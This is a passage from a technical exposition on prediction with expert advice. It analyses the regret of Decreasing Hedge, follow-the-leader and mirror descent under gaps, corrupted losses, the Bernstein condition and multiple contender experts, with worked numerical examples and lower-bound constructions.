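With a fixed rate, the regret does not depend on the size of the gap, provided the game is long enough for the best expert to take over. The takeover needs log N/(ηΔ) rounds and each adds Δ to the regret, so the regret is log N/η. This is the first term of the worst-case bound, and it equals $\sqrt{T\log N/8}$ at the usual rate. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that the regret of this version is at least of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$ even when the best expert never errs and all the others lose 1 in every round. In that case, with a million rounds, the fixed-rate learner still needs about 930 rounds to move half its weight to the best expert.

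The doubling trick has the same weakness and incurs the extra regret again in every block. In a million-day game, its last restart comes after more than 500,000 days.

A learner who knew the gap could choose a better fixed rate. With η = Δ/2, which is 0.05 in the example, the regret on independent data is at most 4 log N/Δ, or 276. But that learner's worst-case bound contains the term ηT/8, which is 6,250 after a million rounds. The decreasing rate avoids this trade-off, and Mourtada and Gaïffas recommend it even when the learner knows T, although its worst-case bound is larger by a factor of √2.

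They also simulated ten experts whose probability of a loss of 1 was 0.3 for the best, 0.4 for two others and 0.5 for the other seven. Over 50 trials, the regret of Decreasing Hedge levelled off close to that of follow-the-leader, and the fixed rate and the doubling trick had larger regret.

### Data that are not independent

Real losses are rarely independent draws from one distribution. Forecasting is harder in some seasons than in others, and a forecaster who did badly yesterday may change methods today.

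Mourtada and Gaïffas extend their result to data without any probabilities. Suppose that from round τ0 onwards one expert's total loss is always lower than every other expert's by at least Δt. The losses may otherwise follow any pattern, and an opponent may choose them. The regret of Decreasing Hedge is then at most

$$\sqrt{\tau_0\log N}+\frac{2.4\log N+1.4\log(1/\Delta)+4}{\Delta}.$$

If the best forecaster's lead is at least 0.1t on every day t from day 10,000 onwards, this gives a regret bound of 263 + 239 = 502 for a game of any length. The first term is the worst-case bound up to day 10,000, and the second bounds the regret after that. A similar bound holds for any version of Hedge whose learning rate never falls below a constant times $\sqrt{\log N/t}$, provided it also has a worst-case bound of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$.

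When losses are random, this result requires only that in every round the best expert's expected loss, given all earlier rounds, is lower than each other expert's by Δ. This is the contender setting with N0 = 1.

Ballarin and colleagues study a different kind of departure from independence, one that is common in economic data. They assume that the distribution of losses stays the same over time but that today's losses may depend on recent ones, as long as the dependence fades quickly enough. For both follow-the-leader and Decreasing Hedge, their bounds on expected regret do not grow with the number of rounds and grow only logarithmically with the number of experts. The results cover forecasts one step ahead. A learner who forecasts a year ahead sees each loss a year late, so that case would need a separate analysis.

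### Corrupted losses

The data may also be mostly random, but with some tampering. Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, give the example of a recommendation system with some malicious users. In their model, nature draws independent losses with a gap, and an adversary then changes the losses that the learner observes. The corruption C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any expert's loss in that round. The learner's pseudo-regret still uses the true losses.

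They prove that Decreasing Hedge has pseudo-regret of order

$$\frac{\log N}{\Delta}+C$$

without knowing C or Δ. The constants in the proof are large, but the argument is easy to follow for a learner who knows the gap and uses the fixed rate η = Δ/2. A standard bound for Hedge limits the regret on the observed losses to log N/η plus η times a sum, which adds up the squared differences between each expert's loss and the best expert's, weighted by the learner's weights. A squared difference is at most 1, and it is zero for the best expert. It is therefore never more than 1/Δ times the amount by which that expert's expected loss exceeds the best, and the whole sum is at most R/Δ in expectation, where R is the pseudo-regret. Switching between true and observed losses costs at most 2C. Together this gives

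$$R\le\frac{\log N}{\eta}+2C+\frac{\eta}{\Delta}R,$$

and with η = Δ/2 the last term is R/2, so $R\le 4\log N/\Delta+4C$. Nothing in the bound on the squared differences requires the observed losses to be random, which is why the argument survives the corruption.

The regret term of order C is unavoidable. Suppose one expert always loses 0 and another always loses 1, but the adversary reports a loss of 0 for both during the first C rounds. The learner can't tell which expert is better in these rounds, so it loses C/2 on average.

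### Why mirror descent recovers slowly

Mirror descent is closely related to FTRL, and both produce Hedge when they use the entropy penalty and a fixed rate. When the rate falls, Decreasing Hedge applies the current rate to all past losses, whereas mirror descent multiplies each loss by the rate that applied when the loss arrived. Mirror descent's weights are therefore proportional to $\exp(-\sum_s\eta_s\ell_i(s))$, and early losses keep their higher rates permanently.

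On clean data this does little harm. Amir and colleagues show that mirror descent matches the rate log N/Δ up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations with two experts, it did better than Decreasing Hedge on clean data but worse on corrupted data.

Suppose there are two experts with a gap of 0.1, and the adversary makes the better one look worse by 1 in each of the first 100 rounds. After that, every loss equals its mean. The better expert's total loss is then 100 higher, and the difference shrinks by 0.1 per round, so it catches up after 1,000 more rounds. By then, the regret of Decreasing Hedge is at most 0.1 × 1,100 = 110.

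Under mirror descent with rates proportional to $1/\sqrt t$, the 100 false losses carry a combined weight proportional to $2\sqrt{100}=20$. The true losses that follow get less and less weight, and by round T they have contributed only $0.1\times2(\sqrt T-10)$. The better expert catches up when $\sqrt T=110$, at round 12,100, so the regret is of order 1,000 instead of 100. In general, mirror descent needs about C/Δ² rounds to recover from this attack, and Amir and colleagues prove that its regret is at least of order C/Δ once C is large enough.

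### Judging the learner on corrupted losses

The learner should be scored on either the true losses or the corrupted ones, depending on what was corrupted. If a faulty rain gauge records the wrong weather, the forecasts are unaffected, so the true losses are the right measure. If the forecasters received bad data, their forecasts were worse, and the corrupted losses are the ones that actually occurred.

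Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, studies the regret on corrupted losses. For Decreasing Hedge it is at most of order

$$\frac{\log N}{\Delta}+\sqrt{\frac{C\log N}{\Delta}},$$

and Ito proves a matching lower bound. The two ways of scoring never differ by more than 2C, so this result implies the bound of Amir and colleagues, while the reverse is not true.

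Hedge's regret grows at most with the square root of C, while follow-the-leader's can grow linearly. An adversary with a budget of C can use it on C rounds of the alternating pattern, which gives follow-the-leader a regret of about C/2. For C = 10,000 this is 5,000, while the square-root term in Hedge's bound is 831 in the running example, before constants. Ito's constants are 100 for the first term and 10 for the second, which make the proven bound much larger than either figure, so the comparison shows only how the regret grows.

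With no corruption, the formula reduces to log N/Δ. When C reaches ΔT, its square-root term becomes $\sqrt{T\log N}$, the worst-case rate. The most damaging corruption in Ito's lower bound makes the good expert look only slightly better than the rest for the first C/Δ rounds, which makes the learner's problem harder.

### A bound based on excess losses

Another route to the rate log N/Δ starts from a worst-case bound that becomes small when the data are easy. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, construct a learner whose regret against every expert k is at most about

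$$c\,\sqrt{\log N\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat\ell(t)-\ell_k(t)\big)^2}$$

on any data, plus a smaller term, where c is a constant and $\hat\ell(t)$ is the learner's loss. The difference inside the brackets is called the excess loss. The sum is at most T, so the bound is never worse than order $\sqrt{T\log N}$. But once the learner has nearly all its weight on expert k, their losses are almost the same and the sum stops growing.

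To achieve this, the learner gives each expert its own learning rate, which falls as that expert's squared excess losses add up. After each round the learner multiplies expert k's weight by $1+\eta_k(\hat\ell(t)-\ell_k(t))$, so experts who beat the learner gain weight. These separate, falling rates add a term that grows like log log T, which is only 2.6 after a million rounds.

The rate under a gap then follows from a short calculation that does not use the details of the algorithm. Let S be the expected total weight the learner gives to experts other than the best one over all rounds.

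- Each unit of misplaced weight costs at least Δ, so the pseudo-regret R is at least ΔS.
- The learner's loss differs from the best expert's by at most the misplaced weight in that round. The expected sum of squared excess losses is therefore at most S.
- The excess-loss bound gives $R\le c\sqrt{S\log N}$. Combined with R ≥ ΔS, this means that S is at most $c^2\log N/\Delta^2$, and so R is at most $c^2\log N/\Delta$.

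The smaller term adds a little to this. With the constants of Gaillard and colleagues, the full bound in the running example is about 1,500 after a million rounds. This is worse than the 526 for Decreasing Hedge, and the more complicated method helps only on other kinds of data.

### When the gap overstates the difficulty

Decreasing Hedge is as good as possible if the gap is all we know about the data, but some problems with a small gap are easy. Suppose all 999 rivals copy the best forecaster, except that each of them, on a random 1% of days, makes a mistake that adds 0.5 to its loss. The gap is only 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, but a rival never does better than the best forecaster, so a single mistake is enough to rule it out.

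Follow-the-leader does this. After about 690 days it has eliminated nearly all the rivals, and its regret is about 690 × 0.005 = 3.4. Decreasing Hedge keeps lowering its learning rate in case the differences are noise, so the best forecaster takes about 69,000 days to reach half the weight, and the regret is about 370.

The Bernstein condition describes this kind of easiness. In its simplest form, it requires that for every expert i other than the best expert, written ∗,

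$$\mathbb E\big[(\ell_i-\ell_*)^2\big]\;\le\;B\;\mathbb E\big[\ell_i-\ell_*\big].$$

The left side measures how much the two experts' losses differ from day to day, and the right side measures how much worse expert i is on average. When B is small, the differences between experts are mostly real rather than luck. A gap of Δ always gives B ≤ 1/Δ, but B can be much smaller. In the example with the copying forecasters, the left side is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so B is 0.5, whereas 1/Δ is 200.

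Mourtada and Gaïffas show that any method with an excess-loss bound has regret of order B log N under this condition. In the copying example B log N is 3.5, close to the regret of follow-the-leader, although the constants in the general bound are larger. They also show that for any T there are data with B = 1 on which Decreasing Hedge has regret of order $\sqrt{T\log N}$, while methods with an excess-loss bound have regret of order log N. On any independent data with a unique best expert, they prove that the regret of Decreasing Hedge eventually reaches at least a constant times $1/(\Delta(\log N)^2)$, so a small gap makes its regret large whatever other regularity the data have.

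Under this condition, a very accurate best expert also helps, because B is at most 1 + 2α/Δ, where α is that expert's expected loss. In the running example α is 0.2 and Δ is 0.1, so B is at most 5, compared with 10 from the gap alone. If the best expert were almost never wrong, B would be close to 1.

A method that exploits the gap needs a learning rate that depends on the data, as in the AdaHedge algorithm of de Rooij and colleagues, or a separate rate for each expert. If the two best experts are equally good and their losses vary independently, the gap is zero and neither approach can avoid regret of order $\sqrt T$. The learner can still gain a lot by ruling out the poor experts quickly.

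## Several possible best experts: the achievable rate

In some pools, several experts could be the best but most could not. These pools fall between the case of a single clearly better expert and the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues study a range of assumptions that covers these cases and work out the smallest regret a learner can guarantee under each.

### Constraint sets

In each round, nature (the usual name for whatever produces the data) picks a probability distribution from a set D and draws the experts' forecasts and the outcome together from it. The distribution therefore determines every expert's expected loss. Nature can base its choice on everything that has happened so far. D is the same in every round, and the learner does not know it.

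If D contains a single distribution, the data are independent draws from it. If D contains every distribution, nature can fix the losses with certainty, which is the worst case. The framework also requires D to be convex, meaning that if D contains two distributions, it contains every mixture of them. Nature can then choose between the two by flipping a biased coin.

For each expert i, define

$$\Delta_i=\inf_{\mu\in D}\;\max_{j}\;\mathbb E_\mu\big[\ell_i-\ell_j\big].$$

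Δ_i is how far expert i trails the best expert under the distribution most favorable to expert i. Expert i is a contender if Δ_i = 0. N0 is the number of contenders, and Δ0 is the smallest positive Δ_i. If every expert is a contender, Δ0 is infinite by convention.

The infimum (inf) also includes experts who can come arbitrarily close to being best without being best. An earlier version of the definition excluded them, which could make Δ0 zero and the bounds meaningless.

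Here are the values for four simple constraint sets:

| What D contains | N0 | Δ0 |
|---|---|---|
| One distribution, with one expert ahead by Δ | 1 | Δ |
| Every distribution under which a certain expert is always ahead by at least Δ | 1 | Δ |
| Every distribution under which a certain expert is ahead by at least Δ on average | 1 | Δ |
| Every distribution | N | infinite |

D can also be the set of all distributions close to a central one. Suppose that under the central distribution, three forecasters have independent losses of 0 or 1, and their probabilities of a loss of 1 are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Nature can shift up to a fraction r of the probability to other outcomes. Shifting a fraction r from days when only the second forecaster is wrong to days when only the first is wrong narrows the gap between their expected losses by 2r.

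| r | N0 | Δ0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.14 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 3 | infinite |

The problem gets harder as r grows, but the gap shrinks only until another forecaster becomes a possible best expert. It then jumps up, because the smallest positive Δ_i now belongs to a forecaster further behind. We can therefore infer little about difficulty from the gap unless we also know N0.

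### Why mixtures count

Suppose there are two kinds of weather and three forecasters with these losses:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled weather | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Stormy weather | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Even mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In both kinds of weather, C loses 0.4 a day more than the best forecaster. If D contained only these two distributions, C would not be a contender. But if the weather alternates for 10,000 days, A and B each lose 5,000 and C loses only 4,000, so a learner who had ruled out C would have regret of at least 1,000. Once D includes mixtures of the two, C is the best forecaster whenever the share of settled weather is between 40% and 60%, so N0 is 3.

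Bilodeau and colleagues give a similar example in which C loses slightly more than 0.5, say 0.51. Under every mixture, some forecaster now beats C, so N0 is 2 and the gap is 0.01. In settled weather C loses 0.51 more than A but 0.49 less than B, so a contender can do much worse than a non-contender on a particular day.

Data often come from a few unknown sources, such as different populations of patients, in an unpredictable order. Bilodeau and colleagues expect that K sources will likely produce at most K contenders if the sources and the experts are reasonably distinct. This is not guaranteed, since C above is a third contender with only two sources. In an extreme case, 1,000 forecasters each state a fixed chance of rain every day, and no two choose the same number. Under squared error, the forecaster who always says x loses x² on a dry day and (1 − x)² on a wet one, and is the best of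 all when it rains on a fraction x of days. All 1,000 are therefore contenders, although there are only two kinds of day.

### The rate

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the minimax rate is

$$\sqrt{T\log N_0}+\frac{\log N}{\Delta_0}.$$

The first term is the worst-case rate for a pool that contains only the contenders. The contenders can remain hard to tell apart throughout the game, so this term keeps growing.

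The second term is the one-time regret from ruling out all the other experts. As with a single best expert, this takes about $\log N/\Delta_0^2$ rounds, and the worst-case regret for the whole pool over those rounds is $\log N/\Delta_0$. In the running example, this is about 690 days and 69 units of loss.

The formula reduces to $(\log N)/\Delta_0$ when there is one contender, because $\log N_0$ is zero, and to $\sqrt{T\log N}$ when every expert is a contender, because the gap is infinite.

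The table shows the running example, with 1,000 forecasters, five contenders and a gap of 0.1, leaving out all constant factors.

| Days | Worst-case rate, 1,000 experts | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 83 | 40 | 69 | 109 |
| 10,000 | 263 | 127 | 69 | 196 |
| 100,000 | 831 | 401 | 69 | 470 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,628 | 1,269 | 69 | 1,338 |

In a short game the sum is larger than the worst-case rate, so knowing that there are only five contenders does not help. In a long game the ratio of the sum to the worst-case rate approaches $\sqrt{\log 5/\log 1{,}000}$, or about 0.48, and no method can improve the rate by more than that factor.

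### Why the non-contenders fall behind

With one best expert, Hoeffding's inequality shows that every other expert falls steadily behind it. This argument fails with several contenders, because a non-contender can get ahead of any one of them. In the example where C loses 0.51, a long run of settled weather puts C far ahead of B, and a long run of storms puts C far ahead of A. C is only guaranteed to fall behind whichever of A and B is doing better.

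Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens at the same speed as with a single best expert. For every non-contender i, every λ > 0 and every way nature can play within D,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{c}\,e^{\lambda(L_c(T)-L_i(T))}\Big]\;\le\;e^{T(\lambda^2/2-\lambda\Delta_0)},$$

where c ranges over the contenders. If expert i is level with or ahead of all the contenders, the quantity inside the expectation is at least 1. Setting λ = Δ0 therefore shows that the chance of this is at most $e^{-T\Delta_0^2/2}$. In the running example, the chance that any of the 995 non-contenders is ahead of all five contenders after 2,000 days is at most 4.5%.

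The proof compares expert i with a committee, a fixed weighted average of the contenders.

1. The best contender's total loss is never higher than a committee's. We can therefore replace the best contender by any committee v whose weights we fix before the game.
2. Whatever has happened so far, one more round multiplies the expectation by at most the largest value of $\mathbb E_\mu\,e^{\lambda(\ell_v-\ell_i)}$ over all μ in D, where $\ell_v$ is the committee's loss. Over T rounds this gives the T-th power.
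3. We want the committee that makes this largest value as small as possible. In this small game the committee moves first and nature replies. Sion's minimax theorem says that the value stays the same if nature moves first, because the expression is convex in v and linear in μ and both sets are convex.
4. If nature moves first, the committee can put all its weight on the best expert under μ. That expert is a contender and is ahead of expert i by at least Δ0 on average.
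5. The difference between two losses lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expectation by $e^{\lambda^2/2-\lambda\Delta_0}$.

Only step 3 needs D to be convex. Suppose we remove the mixtures from D in the example where C loses 0.4. If nature moves first, the committee picks the right forecaster and beats C by 0.4. If the committee moves first, it loses at least 0.5 in one kind of weather, so C beats it there by at least 0.1. The order of moves now matters, and the theorem is false because C finishes ahead of both A and B when the weather alternates.

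If D is convex, applying the same swap to the expected losses themselves shows that, for every non-contender, a single committee beats it by at least Δ0 under every distribution in D. When C loses 0.51, this committee gives half its weight to A and half to B and loses 0.5 in any weather.

In practice, the constraint set D may not be convex. The upper bounds still hold if we add all the mixtures to D, because the larger set contains the original one. The minimax rate for the original set may be lower, but Bilodeau and colleagues leave open whether it is.

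### No learner can avoid the first term

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any number of contenders N0, any pool of at least that size and T large enough, there are data with a gap of 1/2 on which every learner has an expected regret of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{T\log N_0}}{10}.$$

This holds even if the learner knows exactly how nature will play. Suppose the five contenders play the coin-flip game and the other 995 forecasters lose 1 every day. Every learner's expected regret after 10,000 days is then at least about 58. The formula gives a lower bound of only 13, so its factor of 1/10 is loose.

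The bound also applies to smaller gaps, because the class of problems with parameter Δ0 includes every constraint set whose gap is at least Δ0. With one contender, the bound is zero, and the lower bound of order log N/Δ for a single better expert applies instead.

### What "for T large enough" hides

Bilodeau and colleagues call a learner adaptively minimax optimal if there is a constant C such that, for every N, N0 and Δ0, once T is large enough, its worst-case expected regret is at most C times the smallest that a learner who knows N0 and Δ0 in advance can guarantee. The learner used for comparison does not know D or how nature will play, because with that knowledge its regret could be zero or even negative, which would make the comparison too demanding.

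The constant C must be the same for all problems, but "large enough" can depend on N, N0 and Δ0. When there are two or more contenders, the first term grows without limit and the second does not, so the second term no longer matters after enough rounds. A learner whose second term is a thousand times larger therefore still counts as optimal.

In the running example, the first term overtakes log N/Δ0 after about 3,000 days. If the second term were $(\log N)^{3/2}/\Delta_0$, as in Bilodeau and colleagues' bound for their own method with several contenders, the first term would overtake it after about 20,000 days. Both bounds are optimal under the definition.

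Negrea, Campolongo and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Optimal Quantile and Semi-Adversarial Regret via Root-Logarithmic Regularizers*, give a bound with explicit constants for an FTRL method. Its expected regret is never more than $\sqrt{2T\log N}$, and once T exceeds $8\log N/\Delta_0^2$ it is also at most

$$\sqrt{2T\log N_0}+25\,\frac{\log N}{\Delta_0}.$$

In the running example, the second bound starts to apply after about 5,500 days, but because its last term is 1,727, it becomes smaller than the first bound only after about 800,000 days, or more than 2,000 years. A more detailed version of the same result reduces that term to about 162, which makes the second bound smaller than the first after about 7,100 days. Even this version takes about 38,000 days, a little over a century, to fall below the $\sqrt{T\log N}$ bound for Decreasing Hedge.

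These figures are for proven guarantees, and the actual regret may be lower. Even so, having few contenders helps mainly when a learner makes many forecasts, such as one that scores thousands of cases a day.

A stricter definition would require the learner to be near-optimal at every T. Bilodeau and colleagues do not attempt this, because even for independent data with one best expert, the bounds are only known to be tight for large T.

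### An expert who trails by a hair

The gap Δ0 depends only on the non-contender closest to being a contender. Suppose one of the 995 non-contenders in the running example is only 0.001 behind and the other 994 are still 0.1 behind. Then Δ0 is 0.001, and log N/Δ0 rises from 69 to 6,908. The sum of the two terms stays above the worst-case rate for about 26 million days.

Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the learner's regret does not grow without limit as the gap shrinks. The worst-case guarantee always holds, so regret only grows at the worst-case rate for longer, roughly $1/\Delta_0^2$ rounds. This is a fair description if all 995 experts are 0.001 behind, because nobody could tell them apart from the contenders any sooner. But if only one of them is that close, the learner should do about as well as with six contenders.

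Negrea and colleagues show this by giving each expert its own gap. In their analysis, expert i counts as a possible best expert until round $8\log N/\Delta_i^2$, and after that its contribution to the regret is small. That is about 5,500 days for a gap of 0.1 and 55 million days for a gap of 0.001. If $n_t$ is the number of experts who still count in round t, including the contenders, the main part of the bound is

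$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\sqrt{2\log n_t}}{2\sqrt t}.$$

In the example, $n_t$ is 1,000 for the first 5,500 days and 6 after that. After a million days the full bound is about 2,050, compared with 1,960 if the sixth expert were also 0.1 behind. If the analysis uses only the smallest gap, the best available bound for the same method is the worst-case one, 3,717. The learner does not need to know any of the gaps, because the cut-off dates appear only in the proof.

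The refinement gives better upper bounds, but nobody knows whether they are the best possible. Bilodeau and colleagues note that there are no matching lower bounds that depend on all the gaps, even for independent data.

### Limiting how often instead of what

A constraint set limits what can happen in a round but not how often. Models of corrupted data do the opposite. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) uses a general version, which it credits to Zimmert and Seldin and to Ito. One expert is best overall, and the learner's pseudo-regret R satisfies

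$$R\;\ge\;\Delta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\big[1-w_*(t)\big]-C,$$

where $w_*(t)$ is the learner's weight on that expert. Every unit of weight on anyone else costs at least Δ on average, apart from a total allowance C for rounds that break the rule.

Suppose that on one unusual day any of the 1,000 forecasters could be the best. In this model, with a gap of 0.1, that day adds at most 1.1 to C. A constraint set, by contrast, must include that day's distribution in every round, so all 1,000 forecasters become contenders.

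Now suppose the weather determines which of A and B is better, as in the earlier table. In the constraint-set model, they are two possible best experts. In the other model, the allowance C must be at least T/2, because if the weather is evenly split, a learner who always follows whichever forecaster is right beats each of them by T/2. With C that large, the other model guarantees only the worst-case rate.

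Neither model is a special case of the other. Bilodeau and colleagues say their framework does not cover corruption, but they expect the two kinds of analysis could be combined.

### Constraints when the pool is infinite

Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025), in *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, study a similar range between one distribution and all distributions, but for yes-or-no classification. In each round the adversary draws a question from a distribution in a fixed class and chooses the correct answer freely. The learner competes with a possibly infinite set of classification rules. They ask which classes of distributions allow the regret per round to go to zero. With a finite pool of experts this is always possible, since the $\sqrt{T\log N}$ regret bound grows more slowly than T.

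The simplest infinite example is the set of cut-off rules on the interval from 0 to 1, which answer yes to every number below some cut-off. With no constraint, the adversary can always ask about a number between two cut-offs that fit all the earlier answers, and so make the learner wrong about half the time forever. Learning is easy with independent data, and it is still possible if the adversary's distributions cannot concentrate too much on any small region. For example, if the density is never more than ten times the uniform density, two cut-offs that are 0.001 apart disagree on at most 1% of questions, so the learner does not need to tell them apart.

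N0 doesn't capture this kind of easiness. The adversary can choose answers that match any given rule, so every rule could be the best, however similar it is to its neighbours. The 1,000 forecasters who never change their forecast are a similar case. Blanchard and Kpotufe instead base their conditions on how much probability the adversary can put on questions where the rules disagree.

Blanchard and Kpotufe also distinguish an adversary that plans every round in advance from one that reacts to the learner. The reacting adversary is sometimes strictly harder to learn against. But for linear classifiers, the same classes of distributions are learnable in both cases, and one learner succeeds on all of them without knowing which class it faces. Whether such a learner exists for every set of rules is an open question. Blanchard and Kpotufe do not try to find the best possible rates.

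## Why standard exponential weights misses this rate

Decreasing Hedge achieves the best possible rate when one expert is clearly better than the rest and when any expert could be the best, but not between these two cases. With 1,000 forecasters and five contenders, its long-run regret still depends on the logarithm of 1,000, although the minimax rate contains only the logarithm of 5. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this, and that no other learning rate fixed in advance avoids it unless the learner knows how many contenders there are.

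The analysis covers every learning rate of the form $\eta_t=g/\sqrt t$, where $g$ can depend on the number of experts $N$ but not on their losses. The standard choice makes $g$ proportional to $\sqrt{\log N}$.

### Learning slowly and reacting to noise

If there are at least two contenders and the game is long enough, the regret of Decreasing Hedge is at most of order

$$\sqrt T\,\Big(\frac{\log N_0}{g}+g\Big),$$

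plus a start-up cost that does not grow with T.

As in the worst-case bound, the first term is the regret from learning slowly and the second is the regret from reacting to noise. The first now contains log N0 instead of log N because, once the non-contenders have lost their weight, a contender who pulls ahead starts with about 1/N0 of the total.

Both terms come out of the earlier proof for falling rates, which followed the soft minimum of the experts' totals. That proof ignored how much the soft minimum rises whenever the rate falls. If we count the rise, we get

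$$R(T)\le\frac{\log N}{\eta_1}+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(\frac1{\eta_{t+1}}-\frac1{\eta_t}\Big)H_t+\frac18\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the weights after round t, computed at a rate between $\eta_t$ and $\eta_{t+1}$. At first the entropy can be as large as log N. Every non-contender falls steadily behind the best contender, so the non-contenders' share of the weight shrinks to nothing and the entropy settles at log N0 or less. Adding up the sums gives $\sqrt T(\log N_0/g+g/4)$ in the long run.

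Bilodeau and colleagues bound the same two sums, but their proof also covers other regularisers, so their noise term is larger, with g in place of g/4. Using g/4 would double the best learning rate and halve the bracket. Either version gives the same comparisons between tunings, and the brackets below use theirs.

When only one expert is a contender, nearly all the weight ends up on that expert. The entropy and the noise then vanish, and only the start-up regret remains.

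The start-up cost is of order

$$\frac1{\Delta_0}\Big(\frac{(\log N)^2}{g^2}+\log N\Big).$$

If every loss equals its mean, a non-contender in the running example is 0.1t behind the contenders after t days, so its weight relative to a contender's is $e^{-0.1g\sqrt t}$. The five contenders outweigh the other 995 forecasters once $0.1g\sqrt t$ reaches log(995/5) = 5.3, which takes about $2{,}800/g^2$ days. Each of those days adds about 0.1 to the regret, so halving g quadruples the start-up regret.

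### Three ways to set the rate

The table shows three choices of g. The numbers are for the running example and leave out constant factors.

| Choice of g | Long-run regret | Bracket | Start-up cost | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log N}$ | $\sqrt{T\log N}$ | 3.24 | $\log N/\Delta_0$ | 69 |
| 1 | $\log N_0\,\sqrt T$ | 2.61 | $(\log N)^2/\Delta_0$ | 477 |
| $\sqrt{\log N_0}$ | $\sqrt{T\log N_0}$ | 2.54 | $(\log N)^2/(\Delta_0\log N_0)$ | 296 |

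With $g=\sqrt{\log N}$, the noise term dominates once there are a few contenders. The learner reacts to the contenders' fluctuations as strongly as if it were still searching the whole pool, so the rate is no better than in the worst case.

A constant g removes log N from the long-run regret. It does well when there are few contenders but learns too slowly when there are many. If all 1,000 forecasters are contenders, the bracket is 7.91, compared with 5.26 for the standard choice. The start-up regret is also larger by a factor of log N, so a constant g does not achieve the best rate for a single contender.

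The third choice, $g=\sqrt{\log N_0}$, makes the two terms equal and gives the minimax rate for several contenders, but the learner has to know $N_0$. A wrong guess makes the bracket moderately larger. If the learner tunes for five contenders and all 1,000 experts are contenders, the bracket is 6.71, which is 28% more than with the right tuning.

Even this choice incurs more regret in the early rounds than the standard one. Negrea and colleagues explain why a single rate is not ideal. The rate should be of order $\sqrt{\log N_0/t}$ for the contenders, so that the learner does not overreact to noise, and $\sqrt{\log N/t}$ for the other experts, so that their weights vanish quickly. Negrea and colleagues' method in effect gives each expert a rate that depends on its current weight.

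No function g(N) can match the third choice for every N0, because g must stay below some constant to get the right rate with two contenders but grow like $\sqrt{\log N}$ to get it when every expert is a contender.

### The sequences behind the lower bounds

This argument shows only that the upper bounds are too large. To show that the regret itself is too large, Bilodeau and colleagues construct data on which Decreasing Hedge does badly. They assume that N0 is even and split the contenders into two equal halves. There are three kinds of day, and nature can choose any of them or any mixture.

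| Loss on a day of type | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contender | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rest of the first half | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-contenders | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under every mixture, some contender has an expected loss of at most 1/2, while the non-contenders always lose 1. This gap of at least 1/2 lets the learner rule out the non-contenders within a few days.

Alternating between A and B makes the learner pay for reacting to noise:

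1. Before each A day the contenders are level, and the learner loses about 1/2.
2. Before each B day the first half is ahead by 1. Its share of the weight is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, which is about 1/2 + η/4.
3. The first half then loses 1, so the learner loses about 1/2 + η/4.
4. Over the two days each contender loses 1 and the learner loses 1 + η/4.

Regret therefore grows by $\eta/8$ a day on average, and with $\eta_t=g/\sqrt t$ it reaches about $g\sqrt T/4$. With two contenders and the standard rate $2\sqrt{\log N/t}$, the learner's regret after 10,000 days is about 131 in a pool of 1,000 and about 186 in a pool of a million. The contenders and their losses are the same in both cases, but the larger pool has more useless experts, and their number makes the learner set its rate too high.

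To make the learner pay for slow learning, nature alternates A and B for a while and then switches to C days. The first contender now wins every day, but it starts with only 1/N0 of the weight. On each C day the learner loses the share of its weight that is still on other experts, and these losses add up to log N0/η. If the switch comes shortly before the end, the total regret over both phases is close to

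$$\sqrt T\,\Big(\frac{\log N_0}{g}+\frac g4\Big).$$

This equals the long-run upper bound, so the bound is exact to leading order for an even number of contenders. Five contenders must split two against three, which lowers the noise term by 4%. For a learner with g = 1 and 1,000 contenders, the two phases together produce regret of about 700 in 10,000 days, compared with a guaranteed maximum of 263 under the standard rate.

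The formal theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is weaker than these calculations, and it has two parts. The first concerns $g=c\sqrt{\log N}$ and uses the alternating days. For T of at least $16\log N/c^2$, the worst-case regret is at least

$$\frac{c\,\sqrt{T\log N}}{72\,e^{c^2/4}}-\frac1{3c^2}-\frac{\log N}3,$$

provided that N0 is at least 2 and that log(N0 + 1) is at most $c^2\log N/(72e^{c^2/4})-c^2/8$. For c = 2, the rate in most of the earlier examples, this condition requires at least $10^{34}$ experts, and no value of c brings the number below $10^{32}$. The theorem therefore does not cover any real pool. The direct calculation does, because it works for every N, and for c = 2 its leading term is about 49 times as large.

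The second part of the theorem also covers learners who know N0. It requires more than 81 contenders, g no larger than $2\sqrt{\log N_0-\log 81}$ and T of at least $32\log N/g^2$, and it gives a regret of at least

$$\frac{\log N_0\,\sqrt T}{4g}-\frac{3\log N_0}{g^2}.$$

In this proof, nature switches to C days halfway through the game. For large pools, the printed argument needs a longer game than the theorem states, and its last line drops a factor of log N from the constant term. Neither slip affects how the regret grows with T. With g = 1, this part applies only when there are at least 105 contenders, so it does not cover the running example either.

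### How much there is to gain

In the running example, knowing $N_0$ lowers the bracket from 3.24 to 2.54, or by 22%. With a million experts and two contenders, it falls from 3.90 to 1.67, or by 57%. In general, the standard bracket is $(a+1/a)/2$ times the best bracket, where $a=\sqrt{\log N/\log N_0}$. This ratio grows very slowly with the number of experts, and with five contenders it reaches 2 only at about five billion experts.

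A learner who doesn't know N0 can also recover most of the difference with a better fixed rate, such as $g=(\log 2\cdot\log N)^{1/4}$, the geometric mean of the best choices for two contenders and for N contenders. The table compares this compromise with the other two tunings.

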